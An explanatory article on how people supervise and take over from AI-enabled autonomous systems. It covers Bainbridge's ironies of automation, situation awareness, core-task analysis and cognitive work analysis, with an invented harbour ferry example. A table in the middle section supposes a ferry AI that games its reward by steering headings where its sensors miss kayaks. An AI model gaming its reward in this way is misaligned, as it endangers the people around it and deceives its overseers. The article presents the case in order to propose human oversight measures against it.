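# Supervising AI-enabled autonomous systems: task analysis, human intervention and takeover

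## Why autonomous systems still need supervisors, and what supervision involves

An AI-enabled autonomous system is a machine or software agent that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to choose and carry out actions without a person commanding each one. Such systems now include ships, cars, aircraft, trains and office software. Most of them still depend on a supervisor, a person who watches one or more systems and can direct them, stop them or take over from them. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer uses sensor data to control the machinery continuously, while the person sets goals, monitors what happens and acts only occasionally. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology and how to design for them, studied supervisory control in process plants and cockpits long before it involved machine learning.

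Removing the supervisor is seldom an option, because designers do not foresee every situation. Bainbridge (1983) adds in *Ironies of Automation* that some modes of operation cost more to automate than the product justifies, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

### Forms of supervision

In the most familiar form of supervision, the supervisor is inside the vehicle. A pilot using autopilot, or a driver whose car steers itself on a motorway, sits at the controls and can see, hear and feel what the vehicle is doing. Being at the controls does not guarantee that the supervisor is ready to take over. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* cites analyses of recent automated vehicle crashes, which suggest that failures commonly blamed on human error may stem from wrong assumptions in the design.

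When the supervisor is outside the vehicle, the demands on them depend on how much of the driving they do. In remote assistance, the person gives the vehicle information or permission, for instance to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and the vehicle still steers and brakes for itself. The assistant can think about a question for half a minute if the vehicle is waiting at the kerb. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link and has to watch the video continuously. Any delay in the video or the commands affects how the vehicle handles.

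A control room lets staff supervise several systems, or one large one, from a single place, and they may both assist and steer. At sea it is usually called a shore control centre. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes operators there as the back-up when an unmanned ship's own systems fail, and Man and Persson describe the same shift from direct control to supervision in Nordic ferry operations. Norway has gone furthest towards trying this with passengers. In April 2026, *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) reported that the national roads administration planned extensive automated operation on the Lavik–Oppedal route from that autumn. The the concept is for fully autonomous ferries that people monitor from shore. A project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU)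 is to end with a demonstration of remotely supervised passenger ferries with no navigator on board.

People supervise software agents in much the same way as vehicles and ships. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, describes agents that do office work while a human operator monitors them and may intervene if anything goes wrong. The main difference is speed. When software acts faster than anyone can read, the supervisor works "on the loop", which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains as a role in which the person isn't expected to catch an error before it happens. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

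### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator monitors an automatic control system and steps in when conditions become abnormal. She describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer's own errors then cause problems, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the hard parts harder.

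Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge gives the example of a step change, in which an operator moves a process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this in a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may now perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the process or from their own correction. Takeovers usually happen because something is wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual at that moment.

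Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to understand its present state, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

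Supervisors also struggle to keep watching a system when very little happens. Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, put the limit of effective visual attention in such conditions at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Automatic alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Having operators fill in a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nobody can check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and may have no good basis for that if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

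The most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is not possible, but she warned that unknown faults cannot be simulated. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, involved conventional automation and fit her account closely. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* reports that investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and that the pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off when it activated in error.

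Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and cases she knew, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 participants supervised simulated vessels, first through a handover that the automation started and then through a takeover that they had to start themselves. Longer monitoring affected boredom, which had only minor effects on performance. Supervising three vessels, having little time and lacking a decision-support system each reduced performance. The experiment is small, but it suggests that designers should worry at least as much about time and workload as about boredom.

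Another objection, made in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that human factors sympathizes with operators but tends to treat the variability of their performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of its own solutions would work without that variability. If that is right, the main reason to keep a supervisor is the ability to improvise, which designers often distrust, and a design that reduces the job to following procedures loses that ability. Bainbridge had seen part of this problem when she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

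### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Much of what a supervisor loses by not controlling the process is situation awareness. The usual definition, which the National Academies take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A shore supervisor might see a kayak on the display (level 1), understand that it is crossing the ferry's track (level 2), and foresee that the two will meet in a minute (level 3). Each level depends on the one below it, and a person who looks at a screen only after an alarm has to work through all three at once.

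People are less able to detect trouble and take over after automation has been doing the work for a while, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces it to a loss of situation awareness caused by poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the weaker engagement of people who watch instead of acting. She cites a review of major airlines that counted 26 accidents linked to automation from 1972 to 2013. In each, the pilots had serious difficulty following what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) raises the same concern about ships, where a supervisor's mind may wander from a task that does not need constant interaction. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its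 supervisors are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

Researchers dispute how far this holds for professionals in real work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but reduced situation awareness and worsened performance after the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran such a study, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted loss of performance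 on failure tasks did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation, because the fault was in a plant valve and the crews' computerised procedure system kept running throughout. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal an effect, and that the awareness test covered which parameters mattered but not their values. They still regard the question as open for complex work. Their point about the valve matters particularly for autonomous systems. Good support may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the supervisor of an autonomous ferry has to deal with errors by the AI itself.

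### What machine learning changes

Endsley argues that AI inherits all these difficulties, because supervision demands the same things of people however the automated behaviour is produced. She adds five ironies specific to AI. The first is that AI is still not that intelligent. Her evidence for this came partly from the ChatGPT of early 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. Her narrower point, that software that learns from data is weakest in situations unlike its training data, does not depend on one model. It matters for supervision because those are the situations in which a supervisor has to step in.

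The second irony concerns how well supervisors understand the system. They predict what it will do using a mental model, an internal picture of how it works. Conventional automation is already hard to understand this way, and learned systems are harder. They have no distinct rules to inspect, and even their developers may not know which features of a scene they use. An update or further learning can also make the supervisor's mental model wrong without anyone telling the supervisor.

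People might compensate by paying closer attention when they feel unsure, but the third irony is that capable AI also weakens this habit. The habit depends on people knowing when their awareness is poor, and they mostly do not. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how much people knew about a situation and how much they thought they knew. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported over-reliance.

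The remaining two ironies concern judging the AI's output. Limits and biases from the training data stay hidden, and a person who has seen the AI's recommendation tends to anchor on it and look for confirmation, so the human check is less independent than it appears. Fluent natural language makes this worse because it removes cues, such as the source and age of the information, that people normally use to decide how far to trust it. This last problem affects people overseeing software agents more than someone watching a ferry's track on a chart.

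### Design limits, fallback states and a harbour ferry

Two terms from road-vehicle automation help explain when a supervisor matters. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend an autonomous system to work; for a ferry, it might specify wind, visibility, current and traffic. The minimal risk condition is the safest state the system can reach without help, such as a controlled stop. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary of Endsley's advice, includes a safe fallback state among its four recommendations. Bainbridge had already tied the supervisor's role to whether a system can reach a safe state by itself. She wrote that a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and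 failure would have unacceptable consequences, they should not build the process.

The example here and in later calculations is an invented harbour ferry service with illustrative numbers. Supervisors on shore watch unmanned ferries cross a channel 600 m wide at 2.5 m/s. At steady speed, a crossing takes 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 seconds, or four minutes. The sensors detect small craft at 250 m. Under constant braking from 2.5 m/s, a ferry stops in 20 seconds over ½ × 2.5 × 20 = 25 m.

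If a ferry detects a stationary kayak in its path at 250 m and needs 25 m to stop, it can travel another 225 m before it must brake. At 2.5 m/s, that takes 90 seconds, with no safety margin. Even the shortest warm-up that Bainbridge described for manual operators, 15 minutes, is ten times as long. The ferry can stop without help, and often should, but a ferry stopped in mid-channel may be in the way of a cargo ship. The right minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the ferry is and what else is moving.

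### From AI safety problems to human factors measures

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), as summarised by Sodhani (2018), treats accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour and divides them into five research problems. *Safety Challenges of AI in Autonomous Systems* (Karvonen, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2019), a poster from the Finnish research centre VTT, lists eleven human factors measures alongside these problems. The table pairs the problems and measures by content and adds an invented example from the ferry service for each.

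| Problem | A case on the ferry | Measures that Karvonen and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects: the system harms its surroundings while pursuing its goal | The ferry keeps its timetable by forcing kayaks out of the way | Analyse the tasks thoroughly, so that the AI's goals do not conflict with those of others in the same environment; explain the AI's decisions to users and others who need to know, and let people intervene safely |
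| Reward hacking: the system finds a loophole that earns reward in an unintended way | Training rewards few recorded near misses, and the AI learns headings on which its sensors miss small craft | Make the reasons for decisions visible to the user; simplify and visualise them; require human approval before rewarding the system, for example after a new type of action |
| Scalable oversight: the system must perform reasonably on limited information | Staff can review only a few of each day's crossings | Let users monitor the system as supervisors; define how they should supervise it and in which scenarios they should intervene and take over |
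| Safe exploration: trying new actions must not have bad consequences | The AI tries a new approach to the quay in a crosswind, with passengers aboard | Teach people the system's capabilities and limits and how far it may explore; simulate exploration and design the means to supervise it |
| Distributional shift: conditions differ from those in training | An AI trained on summer traffic meets its first drifting ice | Develop forms of interaction and supervision that support adaptation to the new environment; keep people aware of the system's limits as the environment changes |

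These problems have persisted since 2016. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), a position paper, still lists reward hacking among the risks that call for human oversight. The proposed measures vary in usefulness. Task analysis and simulation are established methods that a design team can use now, but developing "means for human-AI interaction" mostly restates the aim. Requiring human approval before a reward applies only while the system is learning, and it works only if the approver can recognise a loophole. The advice to let users monitor the system is open to Bainbridge's objection that people cannot monitor well for rare abnormalities, unless the definitions of when to intervene, which Karvonen and colleagues also ask for, make up for much of this weakness.

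All of this is a theoretical, untested proposal. The same three researchers developed it in *Safety challenges of ai in autonomous systems design* (2020), which they describe as theoretical research and as first steps. That paper uses the concept of "AI awareness", which extends situation awareness to the AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence Awareness* (2019) had already traced the concept through a typical product development process, and Heikkilä, Karvonen and Wahlström, in *AI Awareness in Machine System Design*, want designers to consider it in every phase.

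The design team starts with the job as people do it now. It uses core-task analysis to identify what the job has to achieve, and cognitive work analysis to model the constraints on anyone, human or machine, who does it. The team then specifies the AI's goals and limits and divides the work between AI and supervisor, which includes choosing a level of automation. Next it decides when a person should intervene, whether by giving advice, approving or vetoing an action, stopping the system or taking over, and designs the takeover and the monitoring interface around those moments. The team can work out how many ferries one supervisor can watch only after these steps, and it has to test the answer with real supervisors and keep checking it in service. It may also have to return to earlier steps. For example, if a trial shows that supervisors need two minutes to understand a situation that gives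 them only 90 seconds to respond, the team has to divide the work differently.

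## Core-task analysis: finding out what the present work achieves

A list of duties is a poor guide to what a job achieves, and core-task analysis is a method for finding the work it leaves out. A ferry skipper's list might include casting off, steering, docking and keeping the log, but it would probably omit slowing down for a canoe club or waving a hesitant kayaker across. If a design team automates only the listed duties, people may not notice that nobody is doing the other work until something goes wrong.

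*Acting under uncertainty* (Norros, 2004) defines the core task as the objectives of a job and the content critical to its outcome, which workers should take into account in everything they do. Norros, an industrial psychologist who created the human factors team at VTT, developed core-task analysis there through studies of flexible manufacturing, nuclear plant operation, anaesthesia and the navigation of large ships. She intended it for work with processes that continue whether or not people act. Supervising a ferry also fits this description.

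### Roots in activity theory and ecological psychology

The research began in the early 1980s, when engineers at VTT saw that automation was changing the work of nuclear plant operators. Norros had trained in Dresden, in a school of psychology that studied how people regulate their actions. Nordic nuclear safety projects brought her into contact with Jens Rasmussen, whose models of work are the basis of cognitive work analysis. She also worked with a Finnish group around Yrjö Engeström, who used activity theory to study how workplaces develop.

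Activity theory comes from the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Aleksei Leont'ev. Leont'ev distinguished three levels in what people do. An activity has a motive that society recognises, such as getting people safely across a harbour. People carry it out through actions, each with its own goal, such as docking the ferry. Each action consists of operations that fit the conditions, such as briefly applying reverse thrust in a gust. Engineers can copy the operations and even the actions but still lose part of the activity, because a skipper chooses and adjusts them with the whole crossing in mind.

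Norros took from ecological psychology the idea that a person and their environment form one system. James Gibson, who founded the field, used the word "affordance" for a possibility of action that the environment offers to a particular actor. A gap between two sailing boats is a way through for a skipper who can judge their speeds, but not for a novice. An analyst who studies only the harbour, or only the skipper's thinking, will miss this affordance.

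Analysts can also use a description of the core task to judge performance, by asking whether an action served the purposes of the work. In *Understanding Acting in Complex Environments* (2017), Norros objects that research on decision making treats the environment as a backdrop to thinking, so researchers can judge an action only by its outcome or by whether it followed the prescribed course. Poor actions can pass either test. A skipper may run too close to a kayak without causing an accident, or follow a procedure that doesn't fit the situation.

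### From fieldwork to nine functions

The analysis starts with a model of what the work demands and allows. Analysts describe the work domain from its purposes down to its physical parts, using Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, and describe its rules, tools and organisation with a model of Engeström's. They then sort what they have found into a grid. One side of the grid has three features of the environment:

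- dynamism: the situation changes, often at a pace the worker doesn't control;
- complexity: many elements affect one another;
- uncertainty: chance plays a part, and people's knowledge is incomplete.

The other side has the resources that people bring: skill, knowledge, and collaboration. *Exploring Driver and Operator Behaviour Models in the Context of Automated Driving* (Rämä and Koskinen, 2019) groups reflection with collaboration. Pairing each resource with each of the three demands gives nine core-task functions. The grid supplies only the headings for these functions, so analysts have to work out their content anew for every kind of work.

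Analysts also need to see how people actually do the job. Norros lists observation, video and audio recording, workers' own reports, and interviews that trace a person's actions, either during the work or afterwards using a recording. For events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, analysts can record a simulator run. From this material they build a timeline of what people noticed, how they explained it, what they expected, what they did and which tools they used. The model of the core task helps analysts decide which details matter.

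Finally, the analysts look for patterns that recur across many actions. Norros calls these habits, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and distinguishes three types. Suppose a ferry halts in open water and the display shows an obstacle that the camera doesn't. A supervisor with a reactive habit restarts the ferry as soon as the alarm sounds. One with a confirmative habit recognises a familiar false alarm caused by spray and applies the usual remedy. One with an interpretive habit also considers what the false alarm means, perhaps that the waves are now high enough to cause false alarms on every ferry.

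Norros expects people with interpretive habits to cope better with the unexpected and to learn more from experience. Her 2004 book also gives evidence that expertise does not simply grow with years of service. People developed towards either "reflective" or "confirmative" expertise, depending on their habits and orientation to the work. A design team that interviews only the longest-serving skippers may therefore record routines and mistake them for the whole job.

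### The functions in a control room and on a ferry

*Core-Task Design* (Norros, Savioja and Koskinen, 2015) starts from the renewal of a nuclear power plant's automation and control room. Operators there need skill to cope with dynamism and uncertainty. For dynamism, the function is readiness to act, and for uncertainty it is narrowing the options and testing them. Complexity requires operators to master concepts and comprehend the whole, and uncertainty also requires them to interpret and reorient.

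A falling water level in a tank illustrates these functions. The operators have to be ready to act while the level is still changing. They test whether the cause is a leak or a faulty gauge, work out what the level means for the rest of the plant, and give up their first explanation if later readings contradict it. These demands can conflict, since testing delays action. Norros observes that core tasks usually contain such contradictions, which people have to balance as they work. New screens and controls won't remove these contradictions, so a team can use the functions to check whether a proposed control room still supports the work.

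In the harbour ferry example, suppose each ferry still has a skipper aboard and the team has interviewed and observed the skippers. The table shows what their work might imply for a supervisor on shore. All the entries are invented.

| | Skill | Knowledge | Collaboration and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dynamism** | Notice that a kayak is turning into the ferry's path and be ready to stop the ferry in time | Know how far a ferry travels while stopping, and how wind and current change its track | Agree with an approaching cargo ship who will give way; review afterwards whether the call came early enough |
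| **Complexity** | Attend to one ferry without losing track of the others | Understand that a ferry stopped in mid-channel may block a ship and delay the next departure | Hand over the other ferries to a colleague when one event needs full attention |
| **Uncertainty** | Slow the ferry and move the camera to test whether an echo is a boat or a wave | Recognise conditions that the AI may not have met in training, such as drifting ice | Ask people on the quay what they can see; report near misses so that colleagues learn from them |

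The comparison with the skipper shows what the supervisor would lose by moving ashore. The skipper may feel ice knocking against the hull, while a supervisor might have only a camera image and a chart. The skipper may also see trouble sooner. If a skipper notices a stationary kayak at 400 m, the ferry has (400 − 25) ÷ 2.5 = 150 seconds before it must brake. With the same speed and brakes, a supervisor who relies on the sensors learns of the kayak at 250 m and has 90 seconds, a minute less.

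Waving to a kayaker also belongs in the grid, under collaboration and dynamism, even though it isn't a formal duty. No sensor replaces it, and if the unmanned ferry gives no signal, the kayaker may wait in its path or try to dash across.

### The Helsinki metro drivers

VTT researchers used the method to study Helsinki's plan to automate its metro fully in 2014, with computers driving the trains and staff monitoring them from a control room. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010) examined what the driver contributed to the metro system as a whole. The researchers interviewed 12 people and observed four at work. They then held a "mirror data" workshop, in which researchers show people material from their own work and discuss it with them.

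Besides accelerating, braking and operating the doors, the drivers stayed aware of their surroundings and helped the different parts of the metro organisation communicate. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2011) reports three connected studies and describes in more detail how drivers anticipated, observed, interpreted and reacted to events around the train. For example, a driver who sees someone swaying near the platform edge can slow down before anything happens, then tell the control room what to look for. The researchers concluded that full automation could lower service quality and raise safety issues if planners did not account for these roles.

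The evidence shows that the roles existed, but it is too limited to show how much they mattered. The metro organisation chose the participants in advance and the observation sample was small, both of which the researchers acknowledged as limitations. Drivers who faced replacement also had a reason to stress their own importance. Other cities already ran metros without drivers, so station staff, cameras and platform doors can evidently do some of this work. The conclusion is conditional, and read that way it is convincing, because a planner who doesn't know about a role cannot arrange for anyone else to fill it.

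The Helsinki trains did not become driverless in 2014, and in September 2022 drivers still drove them by lineside signals (grade of automation 1, or GoA1), according to Metropolitan City Area Transport Ltd's *Metro capacity and reliability improvement* (2022). The new plan aimed at GoA2, in which the train runs itself to the next station while a driver handles the doors, gives permission to depart and brakes in an emergency. The company put the cost at €110 million and expected to complete the control system by 2029, with full GoA2 operation around the turn of the 2030s, after new trains had replaced the older ones. It postponed any decision on running without a driver (GoA3, with other staff aboard, or GoA4, with none) until it decided whether to run trains at even shorter intervals.

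The 2022 plan concerned worn-out equipment, passenger numbers and the risk of changing too much at once, and the pandemic had made future demand hard to predict, so this history doesn't prove the researchers right. But the plan did keep one of the hidden roles and made it explicit, since the GoA2 driver is to watch the track for people and foreign objects. Metropolitan City Area Transport Ltd acknowledged that moving from active driving to supervision would affect drivers' vigilance, and promised to give this special attention.

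*D32.4* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, includes a desktop analysis of Swedish train driving, which found that the same step from GoA1 to GoA2 exposes drivers more to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill. In a simulation in the Netherlands, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures. The Helsinki researchers had described drivers as a link between people in the metro system, so designers who change drivers' work also have to study the people drivers work with.

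### Automated cars and remote operation

Rämä and Koskinen were the first to apply core-task analysis to road transport. They compared it with motivational theories, which explain driving by what people want and how much risk they feel, and with the information-processing model, which follows the steps from sensing to response and treats attention as limited. The comparison covered partial automation, in which the driver must monitor the car at all times, and high automation, in which the car can stop by itself. They left out the level in between, where the system monitors the road but the driver remains responsible as the fallback, because they considered the driver's role there ambiguous.

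The two researchers divided driving into subtasks, such as merging and parking, and combined these with circumstances such as traffic jams, darkness and sudden incidents. City driving had 6 subtasks and 12 circumstances, which gave 3 × 6 × 12 = 216 cells across three approaches. Motorway driving had 7 subtasks and 9 circumstances, which gives 189 cells, although the published figure is 169. The researchers wrote in the cells what automation would change, and discussed the results in expert meetings and in two workshops with ten experts. They identified 20 human factors issues from this work.

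Core-task analysis drew attention to where automation helps least. Merging onto the motorway and leaving it were the most demanding parts of the trip, because dynamism, complexity and uncertainty all increase there, and the partial automation in the scenario supported neither manoeuvre. In a city, partial automation might even make driving more complex, since the driver would often have to switch between supported and unsupported driving. In a sudden incident, the driver and a highly automated car might act at the same time and interfere with each other.

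The method also highlighted communication between road users, which the other two approaches mostly missed because they focus on the individual driver. For example, a cyclist passing a car that is about to leave a parking space needs to know what the car will do. But the information-processing model produced about as many issues overall and dealt more directly with attention and workload. A team that used only core-task analysis would probably have found fewer of the problems.

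Rämä and Koskinen called core-task analysis promising for road transport, but Koskinen had co-written the 2015 book on the method, so their judgement is not independent. They also did not observe drivers in the study. The study shows that the grid can help experts think of possible problems, and the list of 20 issues is best treated as a set of hypotheses to test in trials.

Remote operation of road vehicles is harder to analyse because hardly anyone has done the job for long enough to study. *Analyzing the Remote Operation Task to Support Highly Automated Vehicles* (Koskinen, Schrank and colleagues, 2024) examines the job for Hi-Drive, an EU-funded project on automated driving that proposed remote operators for traffic situations automated vehicles cannot handle alone. The researchers describe remote operation as a new profession whose requirements nobody yet knows properly. They applied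 core-task analysis to operating situations from a catalogue of scenarios rather than to observed work, and derived from these situations the demands of the environment and the resources and competence an operator would need.

A team can therefore use the method before the job exists and apply the results when designing the operator's workstation. But the analysis can be only as complete as the catalogue. The metro researchers found that drivers performed roles nobody had listed, and a catalogue written in advance is unlikely to include many roles of that kind.

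### Disputed findings and jobs that do not yet exist

Two analysts could watch the same skipper and fill in the grid differently. Rämä and Koskinen acknowledge that their work is subjective and that another emphasis could have changed some conclusions. Norros calls her three types of habit a "somewhat intuitive" condensation of Peirce's theory. She defends the method on the grounds that analysts infer habits from observed behaviour and compare that behaviour with an explicit model of the core task. Other people can then see where they disagree with an analysis, though this doesn't resolve the disagreement. A ferry team could reduce the problem by having two analysts fill in the grid separately and then asking the skippers about the differences.

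Most of the evidence also comes from VTT and the same few researchers. They have since applied the method widely, to crane operation, surgery, farming and maritime accidents, but this does not show that other researchers would get the same results. The metro studies and the two road studies did not test whether a design based on the method works better than one made without it.

Jansson, Olsson and Fröidh (2023), in *Challenges of replacing train drivers in driverless and unattended railway mainline systems*, studied the train driver's role using a different source, descriptions from Swedish delay logs. These logs record incidents that an interviewee may forget, but they are a poor source for trouble that a driver prevented, because a train that runs on time has no delay to log. A team with access to both interviews and delay logs should use both.

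The most serious objection to using the method for autonomous systems is that it starts from present work, while the future job may be quite different. Its proponents answer that the core task, as Norros and colleagues define it, is the content of an activity that stays relatively stable however people currently carry it out. For example, a ferry service has to bring passengers across without hitting kayaks whether the person in charge stands on the bridge or sits ashore.

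This answer works for the purposes of the service, but less well for the supervisor's share of the work. Rämä and Koskinen themselves conclude that the driver's core task "changes completely" once high automation turns the driver into a passenger. New technology also creates demands that skippers never faced, such as dealing with delayed video, watching three ferries at once, or guessing why an AI has mistaken a buoy for a boat.

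The 2015 book therefore adds two kinds of design work to the study of present practice. Designers create concepts of the future work, and then develop new tools and working practices with the people who will use them. Norros cites concepts for future ship bridges as an example of design based on the core-task model. Such a concept is a guess until someone tries to do the job, but a team can correct it early and cheaply in a simulator.

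The ferry team could start by studying the skippers aboard, then put some of them in a simulated shore centre and repeat the recordings and interviews there. If a supervisor spends ten seconds working out whether a picture is frozen or the water is calm, the team has found a demand it could not have observed on the old ferry. It should add that demand to the grid under "uncertainty" and subtract the ten seconds from the 90 the supervisor has before the ferry must brake.

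## Cognitive work analysis: modelling purposes, decisions and limits

Cognitive work analysis starts from the limits that anyone doing a job must respect. For example, a ferry running at 2.5 m/s needs 25 m to stop, whether a skipper, a shore supervisor or an AI is in charge. Analysts can study such limits before the ferry or its control room exists. Core-task analysis has little material to draw on when a job is new, because it starts from people at work.

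### Origins at Risø

Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed the method at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, which did research in support of nuclear power. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that in the early 1960s the group studied the reliability of reactor equipment and found that accidents happened even when the hardware was extremely reliable. Rasmussen then reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 air transport cases. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents, and the errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

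Designers cannot write a procedure for a situation they have not foreseen, but they can show workers how the system works and what state it is in. To find out what kind of representation would help, Rasmussen and Jensen recorded six professional technicians thinking aloud as they traced faults in eight types of instrument. They analysed 30 of the 45 recordings in detail. The technicians kept changing how they looked at the equipment, for example by considering what a computer was supposed to do, then a circuit inside it, then a transistor that looked burnt. Rasmussen based his abstraction hierarchy on this pattern, a similar study of a power plant, and other people's research on problem solving.

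Six technicians repairing electronics are a narrow basis for a general theory of work. Naikar acknowledges that the Risø group had tested few of its concepts experimentally, and that nobody knew whether they would hold for other kinds of system. Rasmussen published the ideas in a 1986 book, and Kim Vicente's 1999 book on the method made them much more accessible.

### Constraints instead of one correct procedure

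Cognitive work analysis is formative. Naikar and Elix (2016) explain in *Integrated System Design* that formative analysis means working out how people can do a job effectively within its constraints. A constraint is a limit that people must respect in any situation for the system to perform well. By contrast, a normative analysis sets out how people should do the job, usually as a sequence of tasks, and a descriptive analysis records how they do it now.

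A field study of an American fire department, which Naikar and Elix cite, illustrates the difference. A standard procedure forbade teams to approach a fire from opposite sides, because one team could push the fire into the other. One firefighter described an incident in which crews used this forbidden approach as their main tactic. The department accepted such departures if they served its goals and were unlikely to harm anyone. Those two conditions are constraints, and the procedure is one way of satisfying them that suits most fires.

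On the ferry, a procedure might require the AI to hold its speed after detecting a stationary kayak and brake at a fixed distance. The constraint is only that the ferry must have enough room to stop. With the same braking force as at full speed, a ferry moving at half speed (1.25 m/s) stops in 6.25 m. If it detects the kayak at 250 m, it has (250 − 6.25) ÷ 1.25 = 195 seconds before it must brake, compared with 90 seconds at full speed, but the crossing takes eight minutes instead of four. Both speeds satisfy the constraint, so whoever controls the ferry can choose between them according to the traffic and the timetable.

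Procedures are still useful because they save thinking time and make people's actions predictable to their colleagues. A model of the constraints helps a design team see when a procedure will stop working.

### The five phases

**Work domain analysis** comes first. Analysts model the system's purposes, priorities, functions and physical resources without deciding who does what. They draw the result as an abstraction hierarchy, which designers use to decide what information people and machines need, including in situations nobody has foreseen.

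**Control task analysis**, which some researchers call activity analysis, covers what has to happen in recurring situations. Analysts may begin with a grid of situations, such as docking or fog, and functions, such as watching for small craft. They then draw a decision ladder for each important decision. Designers can use the results to see which decisions the system has to support and what each one depends on.

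**Strategies analysis** identifies the ways someone could carry out each of those tasks. Analysts draw a flow chart, called an information flow map, for every workable strategy, including those that people avoid because they take too much effort. Under time pressure, people tend to recognise a situation and act on it without comparing options. An AI might compare dozens of possible tracks in the same time, so designers should know about this strategy even if no skipper uses it.

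**Social organisation and cooperation analysis** examines who could do the work and how they would coordinate. Designers use it to plan teams and to decide what automation should be able to do.

**Worker competencies analysis** identifies the abilities the work requires and informs training and the form of displays. It relies on Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Steering is skill-based because an experienced driver does it continuously and without much thought. Stopping at a red light is rule-based. Working out the travel time to an unfamiliar place is knowledge-based because it takes deliberate reasoning. A ferry supervisor needs all three kinds of behaviour but seldom steers, so training has to include steering.

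### An abstraction hierarchy for the ferry

The table gives a short hierarchy for the invented ferry service. A real one would have many more entries.

| Level | Entries for the ferry |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose: what the system is for | Carry passengers across the harbour safely and on time |
| Abstract function: priorities and balances it must maintain | Keep a safe distance from other craft; keep the channel clear for ships; keep to the timetable |
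| Generalised function: what has to happen | Detect and track small craft; control speed and course; let nearby craft know what the ferry will do |
| Physical function: what the equipment can do | Detect small craft at 250 m; stop within 25 m; sound a horn and show lights; send video ashore |
| Physical form: the objects and their layout | Cameras, radar, thrusters, horn and lights, and their positions on the ferry; the 600 m channel and its quays |

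Moving up the table from any entry explains why it is there, and moving down explains how the system achieves it. For example, one function of the ferry is to let nearby craft know what it will do. It does this to keep a safe distance from them and so get its passengers across safely. It communicates by sounding a horn and showing lights, which depends on the physical horn and lights on its roof.

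This chain is weak at one link because the skipper could wave a hesitant kayaker across, but a horn can only give a warning. The design team can see from the hierarchy that the function remains but one means of performing it has gone, and can look for a replacement, such as a light signal that kayakers would understand.

The hierarchy is also useful when equipment fails in a way nobody planned for. If the thrusters stop responding, a supervisor can go up to the priority of keeping a safe distance and look for other ways to achieve it. The horn still works, and somebody ashore could radio an approaching ship. The links also show conflicts, such as between stopping for a kayak and keeping the channel clear.

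### A decision ladder for a kayak on a crossing course

The steps up the left side of a decision ladder lead from noticing something to understanding the situation. At the top, somebody weighs the options against the goals. The steps down the right side lead from the chosen task to the action.

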